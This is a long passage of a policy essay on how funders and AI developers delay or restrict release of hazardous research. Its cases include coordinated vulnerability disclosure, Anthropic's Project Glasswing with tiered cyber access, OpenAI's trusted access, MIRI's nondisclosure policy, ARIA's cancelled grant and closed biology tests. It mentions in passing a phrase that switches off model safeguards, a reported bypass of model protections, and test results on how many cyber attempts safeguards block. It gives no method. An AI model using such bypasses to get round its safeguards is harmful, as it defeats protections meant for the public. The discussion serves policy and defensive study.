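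Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in January 2026 that commercial pressure meant some work could not be "shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He didn't say whether the six-month embargo was still in force. Later that year, some of DeepMind's British staff protested about a separate restraint, a contract clause that barred them for life from criticising Google. Google stopped applying the clause to new employees after they leave but did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

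An internal embargo is weaker than a date in a contract or licence, even if both last the same number of months. DeepMind made its own embargo rule, and could presumably lengthen the period or drop the end date without asking anyone outside Google. Still, a researcher whose paper DeepMind held for six months would at least have known when to object to further delay.

### When the date and the danger don't match

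A fixed delay doesn't adjust to how dangerous a paper still is. For example, a team might discover a phrase that switches off the safeguards of several popular models, under a contract that sets publication for twelve months later. If the developers repair their models in three weeks, the public still has to wait another eleven months for a useful paper that is now harmless. If one developer still hasn't fixed its model after a year, the team will publish a working attack.

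Supporters of fixed dates reply that a date is harder to postpone quietly than a decision left to judgement. A funder that has promised to publish "when it is safe" can delay for years without announcing anything. A funder that has promised to publish on 1 March can delay only by breaking or renegotiating the promise, and either is likely to leave a record. Harvard's yearly report on exceptions creates such a record inside the university, though not necessarily a public one. The Business Source License is stricter, because an owner can't extend the restrictions on a version past its fourth anniversary.

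This reply holds for quiet extensions only if the funder can't extend the date by itself. The parties also need to agree on when the delay begins. At the universities it begins when the sponsor receives a manuscript, and in the licences when the owner makes a version available, so a team that never declares its work finished can delay release forever. The contract could prevent this by including a latest possible release date.

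Fixed delays make most sense where the funder's reason for waiting is commercial, because a commercial advantage fades with time. The danger from publishing a working attack may fade in a week or not at all, so a fixed date may be the wrong one even if nobody can move it quietly. For hazardous work, the parties could treat the date as a default and write down in advance what would change it.

When several institutions run one study, Harvard will generally agree to wait up to 18 months so that the lead investigator can publish the combined data first, but its own researchers may publish sooner to warn people about an urgent health or safety problem. A contract for AI safety research could include nearly the same exception. It could also allow a single extension of fixed length if an outside reviewer agrees in writing that the hazard remains, much as some deadlines for disclosing software flaws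 allow extra time for a late repair. The funder would then have to announce the new date, but wouldn't have to describe the hazard.

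## The case for giving defenders access first

Under a defenders-first policy, the restricted period ends when developers fix the problem. If they could fix it in three weeks, the team that found it would publish after three weeks rather than on a date set in a contract a year earlier.

The argument is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker who reads about a software flaw may need only a few days to exploit it, while the software's maker has to write a repair, test it and persuade people to install it. Suppose the attacker needs 5 days and the repair takes 20. If a researcher publishes the flaw on the first day, users are exposed for 15 days. If the researcher tells only the maker, users stay safe unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. So the policy works best when somebody can repair the problem and attackers probably don't know about it yet.

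Developers can fix a hosted AI model much more easily than downloaded copies, which they can't recall. A finding that affects those copies may never be safe to publish.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In software security, coordinated disclosure usually runs as follows:

1. The finder sends a private report to the maintainer, the person or company that looks after the software.
2. The maintainer acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real.
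3. The maintainer writes and releases a repair, known as a patch.
4. If no patch has appeared by a deadline, the finder goes public anyway.
5. If there is a patch, the finder publishes the full technical details after users have had time to install it.

The deadline exists because some maintainers ignore reports. Without it, a maintainer could extend the restricted period forever by doing nothing, and users would never learn that they were at risk. But enforcing the deadline sometimes means publishing a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

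Anthropic follows this procedure when its Claude models find flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* compares the new deadlines with the old ones.

| Term | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
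|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before taking an unanswered report to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 1 February 2027. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 16 February, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. The deadline is 3 March, or 17 March if the maintainer is making progress and asks for the 14-day extension. If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 February, Anthropic may announce the flaw then but will generally withhold the full technical details until 22 March. The policy doesn't specify how much Anthropic will reveal if the deadline passes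 without a patch. Anthropic reserves the right to change a deadline in "extenuating circumstances".

The company shortened the deadlines because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), a member of an open-source security mailing list had raised a related worry in April that people who use public AI services to work on secret flaws may be adding those flaws to the services' training data. Google's security research team, Project Zero, is also cutting its 90-day deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

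A longer deadline gives attackers more time to find the flaw independently. Assuming, for illustration, a 1% chance each day that one does, the chance is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. But the shorter deadline is safer only if the maintainer can meet it. If the repair takes 60 days, a 30-day deadline reveals the flaw to attackers a month before it is fixed. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that the maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic replies that models can help with repairs as well as discovery, and it includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can.

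### Proving that a secret report exists

During the restricted period, outsiders have to take the finder's word that it has found anything. A cryptographic hash lets the finder make a claim now that others can check later. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string.

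Suppose a researcher finishes a report on 1 March and posts its hash on a public website. Nobody can learn anything about the flaw from the hash. The maintainer releases a patch in April, and the researcher then publishes the report. Anyone can run the report through the same function, and if the result matches the string from 1 March, the report already existed on that date and nobody has altered it since. (A very short report needs some random characters added to it, because otherwise an attacker could guess likely wordings and test each one against the hash.)

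Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, though the company's disclosure policy doesn't mention them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash comes from a file that includes the software's name, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, then adds the flaw's severity. It names the software only when the disclosure period ends.

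The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash, so independent proof of timing would require a copy of the page from that day. A hash also can't prove that the flaw is real, and a finder could post hundreds of hashes and open only the impressive ones. Anthropic limits this last problem by never removing a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding, so readers can count the hashes it never opened.

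Safety researchers could use hashes for other withheld work. A team that withholds 500 test questions could post a hash of the file on the day it publishes its scores. When it releases the questions, anyone could confirm that the team hadn't replaced any of them.

### Who joined Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the defenders-first policy to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from public sale and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In June, it estimated that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

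Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

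Anthropic committed most of the funding as credits for using the model, worth up to $100 million. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

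Anthropic asked for fairly little in return. Partners would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would publish a report within 90 days. At first, confidentiality agreements also limited what partners could tell outsiders. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners had asked for these agreements and the company later loosened them. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing.

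Glasswing therefore has two restricted periods that end under different conditions. A report about a flaw becomes public once someone patches the flaw or a deadline passes. The model becomes public when Anthropic decides its safeguards are good enough, even if no one has repaired the flaws.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In October, the company said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds from April to July, and that it had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software itself. It expects the true number to be at least five times higher because the figures come from a survey of only some partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

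Those figures count discoveries, but users are safer only when somebody repairs the flaws. The best public evidence on repairs covers the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the repair figures for May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives those for November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
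| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals in November, and maintainers had received some of the reports only days before. The backlog is also bigger than the table shows, because outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but fewer than a third of that number had reached maintainers through those firms. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check and report findings, though some of the confirmed flaws are duplicates or flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

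Some accounts, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, make the record look worse than it is by comparing the 97 patches with the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing had found by May. The larger figure includes flaws that companies found in their own products, but the dashboard counts only repairs to open-source software. A company that found and fixed 200 flaws in its own programs would add 200 to the count of flaws and nothing to the count of patches.

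Even so, 12% is a poor result, because a head start helps only to the extent that people use it to make repairs. Finding more flaws can still be useful, since attackers would eventually have found many of them anyway and a maintainer with a long list can at least fix the worst ones first. But extra discoveries may slow the important repairs if a volunteer receives more reports than they can handle. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings.

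The backlog has also made the disclosure deadlines harder to keep. In June, the security company VulnCheck checked the ledger and found ten undisclosed flaws past Anthropic's 90-day deadline, with another 168 due to reach it within a month. By November, Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on overdue high and critical flaws before publishing them. The extension probably helps users of the unpatched software, but it also makes the next deadline easier for maintainers to ignore.

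### What opened in June and what stayed closed

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of that class. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model now because it had greater confidence in the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how soon Anthropic was selling a version of a model it had restricted to a handful of organisations.

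The two statements are easier to reconcile given what Anthropic released. After two months, the public got the model's general abilities through Fable 5, which blocked high-risk requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and passed most of them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the version with the full cyber abilities that had caused the alarm. Anthropic also didn't wait for the repairs to be finished, since maintainers had patched only 97 of the reported open-source flaws less than three weeks before the release.

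Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass part of the models' protections. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government lifted the restriction at the end of June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. A group of US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5.

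Anthropic then widened access to Mythos 5 without giving most of the new users direct access to the model. From 21 August, business customers could have it scan their own code and received a list of flaws with suggested patches. They couldn't prompt the model, so they couldn't ask it to write an attack. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a particular kind of output. This is a strict form of the structured access that Shevlane proposed, and it suits defenders who need fixes for their code more than they need to use the model directly.

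In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on its other models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the combined programme's three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws |
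| Red Team | Company and government testing teams, security testing firms | The above, plus simulated attacks on systems the applicant has permission to test |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | The fewest blocks |

Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier, where Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government. A test of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much a user's tier affects the cyber work they can do with the model. Anthropic gave the model ten multi-stage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

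### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI has also given vetted users cyber abilities that it withholds from everyone else, an arrangement that AI companies call trusted access. It tested a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected users, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. DW reports that OpenAI was later asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

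The company separated restricted and public access more sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

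As with Fable and Mythos, the public got the general model and chosen users got the hazardous abilities. Both companies are using staged access, changing the strictness of the safeguards along with the size of the group. The word "release" is therefore ambiguous, and someone who reads that Astra is available to ChatGPT subscribers could reasonably think the restricted period has ended, even though its cyber functions are still restricted.

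### The US request for early access

The US government has asked for access before other defenders. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced its Glasswing expansion. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold on a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

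Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this. Tom's Hardware, for instance, describes 30 days before any wider release, and adds that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft of the order. But the trusted partners would also get the model before the public. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and used the full period, companies like the Glasswing members could get it on 31 March, and the public some time later. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

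The framework would also let developers work with the government to choose the partners. The order doesn't explain how, and the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the undefined criteria could affect competition between businesses. A bank that gets a powerful model two months before its rivals can repair its systems sooner, but it can probably use the model for other purposes too.

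Two good reasons to give a government access first are that it runs systems many people depend on and that it can warn others. The White House also asks for wider access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. But the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so people in other countries may not regard it as a defender. The order allows for confidentiality rules and limits on use, but leaves their content to the framework.

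The order expressly avoids creating a mandatory pre-release licence or permit, so a developer could decline to take part. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, leaving Anthropic no choice. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

### Large firms and small maintainers

Critics of defenders-first policies object that the defenders given early access tend to be large companies. Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners were large companies that already had big security teams. Some also sell security products, so early access may have given them a commercial advantage as well as a chance to protect their customers.

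The usual reply is that repairing widely used software protects everyone who uses it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office gets the patch without taking part in Glasswing. That is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems and browsers. The argument is weaker for a bank, whose repairs to its own systems mostly protect the bank and its customers. Giving large partners early access also doesn't help a small company that wrote its own booking software, because none of them will look for flaws in it.

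Anthropic has since let small security firms, maintainers and individual researchers apply for the Defense tier, and it aims to answer within a few days. A maintainer with no record of security work may still have trouble qualifying, and individuals can't join the Red Team tier. By October, the launch partners had had a six-month head start.

Funding in credits also favours organisations that already have staff. A company with fifty security engineers can use credits to save money on work it would do anyway, but a volunteer who maintains a popular program in the evenings may have more use for a salary. Anthropic's launch package offered up to $25 in credits for every dollar of cash, and its August fund for open-source security added $35 million in credits. Credits can pay for models that write patches, but they don't pay the person who has to read each patch and take responsibility for it.

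### Anthropic as judge of its own release

Anthropic sells models, and under Glasswing it also decided that Mythos was too dangerous to sell, chose who could use it, counted the flaws and then decided that Fable 5 was safe enough for the public. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. He also thought something in the data was "fishy", though he couldn't work out what.

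Two safeguards partly answer that complaint. Six outside security firms check many of Anthropic's findings, and they found that 94% of those they reviewed were real. The ledger lets anyone check a published report against its earlier hash. But the firms work for Anthropic, and well over half of the reports that maintainers had received by November came straight from the company without the firms' review. A hash also can't show outsiders whether Fable 5's safeguards were ready on 9 June.

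The developer knows its model best and can act quickly. Waiting for an outside judge could waste the head start that defenders are supposed to get. A government can also overrule the developer. When the US government did so in June, it stopped everyone from using the models for more than two weeks without giving Anthropic detailed reasons. Even if the concern was real, it is hard to see that as an improvement in accountability.

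A developer could make its judgement easier to check while still making the decision itself. Before the restricted period begins, it could publish its conditions for release, such as a minimum safeguard score on a named test, or patches for a stated share of the critical flaws. An outside evaluator with early access could then confirm whether those conditions had been met. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be the right home for work like Glasswing. Such a body could also choose the defenders, which would be harder for a company that sells to most of them.

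## The case for restriction with no release date

Under this policy, a finding stays restricted until somebody shows that publishing it would be safe. Supporters of the policy want the people who favour release to make their case first, because nobody can take back a published finding.

The other forms of delay make sense only if the reason for waiting will go away, but some dangers last. If a researcher discovered an easier way to make a virus spread, no company could send out a patch as it would for a software flaw. A general method for making AI systems more capable would also remain useful to any careless developer with the computers to run it. With no date or event to wait for, someone has to decide whether and when to release the work.

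Suppose a tool would be worth £1 million a month to the public, but there is a 10% chance that criminals could use it to do £200 million of damage. The expected damage from publishing it is £20 million. Waiting six months costs the public only £6 million, which is worthwhile if the team spends those months finding out whether the tool is dangerous. If the team learns nothing, it will face the same choice in month seven, and the same calculation will favour waiting again. After 20 months, the delay will have cost as much as the expected damage, and the team will be no closer to a decision. The irreversibility of publication therefore justifies waiting while somebody investigates, but is a poor reason to shelve the work without investigating it.

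### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted this policy for most of its research in November 2018, about three months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. MIRI did theoretical research on how to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would pursue the goals its makers intended. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

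Soares worried that nobody can tell in advance where a basic idea will lead. He thought MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It helps programmers control errors but doesn't make computers any faster, and in that case MIRI should spread its ideas widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a photograph of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning systems that can. Publishing them might then help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. It could take years to find out which comparison was right, so Soares thought very long delays might be necessary.

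He also thought that secrecy would help his colleagues think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. Researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared. This is a sensible reason to let people talk in private, but the evidence consists of the staff's own impressions and doesn't show that the ideas were better. It is also only a reason to delay the decision about publishing until researchers have had the idea, as Soares himself suggested.

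Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers takes time. He compared its unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to other people than the equations that James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. Any busy laboratory could give these reasons for publishing slowly. But when a policy combines them with fear of misuse, outsiders can't tell whether a result is missing because it is dangerous or because nobody had time to write it up.

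Soares predicted that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems. He acknowledged that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. But MIRI would know more by then, and could choose to share a result only with other closed safety groups.

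Donors can struggle to judge secret research because a group with dangerous findings looks much the same from outside as a group that has found nothing. If donors refuse to fund work they can't read, they encourage researchers to publish hazards to prove they have been working. But if they accept secrecy as an explanation, they may end up paying for idleness. They could judge MIRI by what it had published before 2018, such as its method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but an old record becomes a worse guide every year. A large donor could ask to read the unpublished work in confidence, and smaller donors could follow its lead.

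MIRI still attracted large grants despite its secrecy. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $7,703,750 for the institute's general support. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. A small donor could treat the grant as an endorsement, but would then be relying on the committee's opinion as well as MIRI's.

By December 2020, MIRI had concluded that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. It dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn towards public awareness and governance to 2023 (MIRI 2024). Ambitious research often fails in the open too, so this isn't strong evidence against secrecy. But when open research fails, other people can see what the team tried and perhaps find the mistake. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that MIRI's policy was useful if only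 because it would generate data about the consequences, but the policy kept the best data, the research results, private by default.

### ARIA's £18 million grant

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder created by an Act of Parliament, planned to pay for an entire organisation that would control the release of its own research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. The original idea was to keep a powerful AI system securely isolated and use it to design simpler systems for jobs such as running a power grid, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Technical Area 2 (TA2) was the machine learning part. Its researchers would take a leading model and train it further to do the following:

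1. Describe the real system, such as the grid, in mathematical terms.
2. Draw reliable conclusions from that description.
3. Check whether a proposed action is safe.
4. Train a controller that does the job within the safety limits and switches to a more cautious backup if a check fails.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an April 2025 call for proposals, warned that these abilities would carry "substantial misuse risks" if the project succeeded. A system that can model a grid well enough to keep it running could probably also find ways to bring it down. ARIA wanted security that could prevent the technology from spreading "unintentionally and irreversibly".

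ARIA set out the main terms in a second call in June, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025). ARIA would give the full £18 million to one nonprofit in the United Kingdom, for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million more, a fifth of ARIA's grant, if ARIA made the award. Technical work would take place in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights and concrete algorithmic ideas.

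For-profit companies couldn't receive the grant, and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect either to meet its governance and security standards. A university that promises its staff freedom to publish would also have struggled with the secrecy. Companies and universities could still take part by creating an affiliated nonprofit. The nonprofit could share its parent's name and accept its money, but needed a separate board and legal structure.

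The board's "sole mission" would be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity. ARIA also wanted a process for reviewing each kind of release, including papers, access through a programming interface, commercial licences and model weights. The organisation could have published a paper while keeping the weights closed, or given the technology only to the teams building applications for ARIA. But ARIA set no release date and left applicants to propose how they would decide when to make inventions public.

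A board like this may well become too cautious, because everyone will know whom to blame if it releases something that criminals then use, but hardly anyone will notice if it withholds something useful. ARIA asked applicants how they would choose and replace board members and what incentives those members would face. It also planned to have researchers in another part of the programme look for weaknesses in the organisation's release procedure. That would have been a better check than an internal committee, even though ARIA would have been funding both the researchers and the organisation.

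ARIA also had to consider the period after 2027, when its funding would have run out but there would still be secrets to protect. It asked applicants how they would make the nonprofit structure as close to permanent as possible and stop the technology from passing to another owner through a restructuring or an exclusive licence. Without such protections, a company could have waited for the grant to end and then acquired work that ARIA had kept out of commercial hands.

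### From trade secrets to terms proposed by applicants

ARIA originally took a stricter position on ownership. In August 2024, it told potential applicants that the organisation could file patents but that most of its patentable inventions should more likely be trade secrets (ARIA, 2024). This choice affects how long the restriction lasts, because patents are public and eventually expire, while a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it.

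ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, which has the same wording on patents, said that much of the research would "not be public by default". It also encouraged the organisation to form partnerships with similar bodies abroad, particularly to share information important to their joint safety. Some other laboratories might therefore have had access to research that was closed to the public.

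By April 2025, ARIA had dropped its preference for trade secrets. It set no requirements for how the organisation should handle intellectual property and asked applicants to propose their own terms, a position it repeated in June. Applicants could start from ARIA's standard terms and argue for changes. This was reasonable for an organisation that didn't exist yet, but outsiders couldn't know how closed the research would be until ARIA chose a winner and somebody published the agreement.

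### Why ARIA cancelled the grant

ARIA funded a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, with a budget of £1 million for up to five teams. Shortly before the final deadline of 1 October 2025, it abandoned the selection without choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November.

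Leading AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He now thought many of the abilities TA2 was supposed to develop would soon emerge without it, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. ARIA had reserved the right to fund no one, but some teams had presumably spent the summer on applications of up to 50 pages.

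The cancellation didn't test closed research, because no organisation received the grant and so none withheld a result or had to decide whether to release one. The strict secrecy requirements may have discouraged some good applicants, but Dalrymple gave a different reason for stopping. Teams were free to publish their answers to ARIA's questions about governance, so another funder might still be able to borrow from them.

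The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools. The tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default. ARIA already intended to make them open before it cancelled TA2, so it increased spending on open work without opening the closed part of the programme. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the tools to train models to write software with proofs that a computer can check.

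The programme still leaves room for some secrecy, since Ammann allows proprietary or sensitive components in the applications that teams build with the tools. ARIA now calls this applications work "Technical Area 2", but the name's meaning depends on the date of the document. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page marks the original Technical Area 2 as cancelled and invites proposals for security software instead.

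ARIA changed its plans for applications because, according to its main *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a difficulty for supporters of indefinite restriction. If another developer is about to release something just as dangerous, keeping your own version closed prevents little harm and denies the public any good it would have done. The case for indefinite restriction is much stronger when a result is hard to reproduce, or when the few other groups that could do so have agreed to keep it closed too.

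### Biology tests with closed and open questions

People who test AI models' knowledge of biology face a similar choice about individual questions. A realistic question about a dangerous procedure may reveal dangerous information, and a correct answer almost certainly will. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, helped build two tests that handle this risk differently, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

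The center worked on the virology test with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, and other researchers. The test covers practical problems in a virus laboratory, which scientists usually learn to solve through experience. Its makers share the questions only with vetted users, but they published a paper about the method and the scores. In April 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Governments could learn that a model had outscored the experts without anyone publishing the questions.

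WMDP, released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its makers replaced the most hazardous questions with safer ones about related or prerequisite knowledge. They removed sensitive material and published the rest, so a student at home can run the test and look for bad questions without applying for access, and the makers don't have to decide who is trustworthy.

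Substitutes measure the danger only indirectly. If a developer trains its model to forget the topics in WMDP, the score will fall, but the model may still be able to help with a dangerous procedure that the questions come close to but don't cover. A closed test can include questions about the dangerous skill itself, and developers can't easily train on them. But if a question has the wrong answer marked as correct, only a vetted user can find the mistake.

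A funder could pay for both the closed test and its open substitute, and have vetted users run them on the same ten models and publish both sets of scores. If the models ranked in roughly the same order on both, outsiders could rely on the open version for most purposes. Otherwise, everyone would know not to trust it. The funder should also ask for written vetting criteria and for someone other than the test's makers to hear appeals, because a researcher refused access to a closed test has no other way to check its results.

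### Checking work that stays closed

Critics are right that mistakes in closed work can last for years, and that whoever holds the results can describe an embarrassing one as dangerous. A funder can reduce both problems without publishing the hazardous parts.

The funder can start by sending in vetted reviewers. They would sign a confidentiality agreement, read everything, including the failed experiments, and publish a verdict. The holder of the research could remove hazardous details from the verdict but couldn't change its conclusion. The funder should pick the reviewers, since the holder would be tempted to pick its friends. One per cent of an £18 million grant is £180,000, which would pay several specialists for a few weeks each. But a handful of reviewers can't replace open scrutiny, and in a small field they may know the holder well.

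The holder can also publish a summary of what it studied, how much it spent, whether the work succeeded, what sort of harm it fears and who has reviewed the decision. Soares did some of this when he described MIRI's general aims, which included finding a more transparent alternative to the usual way of training AI systems, while withholding the technical details. But he was describing plans, whereas a summary at the end would tell other researchers which broad approaches had failed and give donors something to judge. The summary can't prove that the work is good, although publishing a hash of the full report would let others check later that the holder hadn't rewritten the report. Sometimes even a summary reveals too much, because the news that something is possible will encourage others to look for it.

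Scheduled reviews address the risk that people will forget the withheld work. On a set date each year, the holder would have to review every withheld item and give written reasons for keeping it closed. It would check whether someone else has published the same thing, whether a defence now exists and whether part of the item could be released safely. Unlike the end of a fixed delay, the review date would not require the holder to release anything.

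The review also needs a standard that a result could meet. Nobody can prove that a paper will never help a criminal, so a board that demands such proof in effect makes the restriction permanent. A board can realistically judge whether publication would add much to what a capable attacker could already find or do. OpenAI applied roughly that standard when it released the largest GPT-2.

A yearly review can still become a formality, especially if the people who made the original decision conduct it. To prevent this, the decision could pass to an outside panel after, say, three renewals. The funder should also name a successor, such as a government institute, to take over the files and reviews if the holder closed or moved to other work. MIRI changed direction within about two years of adopting its policy, and a group that has stopped doing a kind of research may have nobody left who wants to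 reread it.

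## Whether tests must stay secret to stay valid

Unlike most research, a test may stop being useful once everybody has read it, because contamination can make its scores meaningless. This can happen even if the questions are harmless, so it is a separate reason for secrecy from the hazards that keep some biology tests closed.

People can't correct test questions they aren't allowed to read. The dispute is over whether a test is damaged more by developers training on its questions or by mistakes that outside readers would have caught.

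### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

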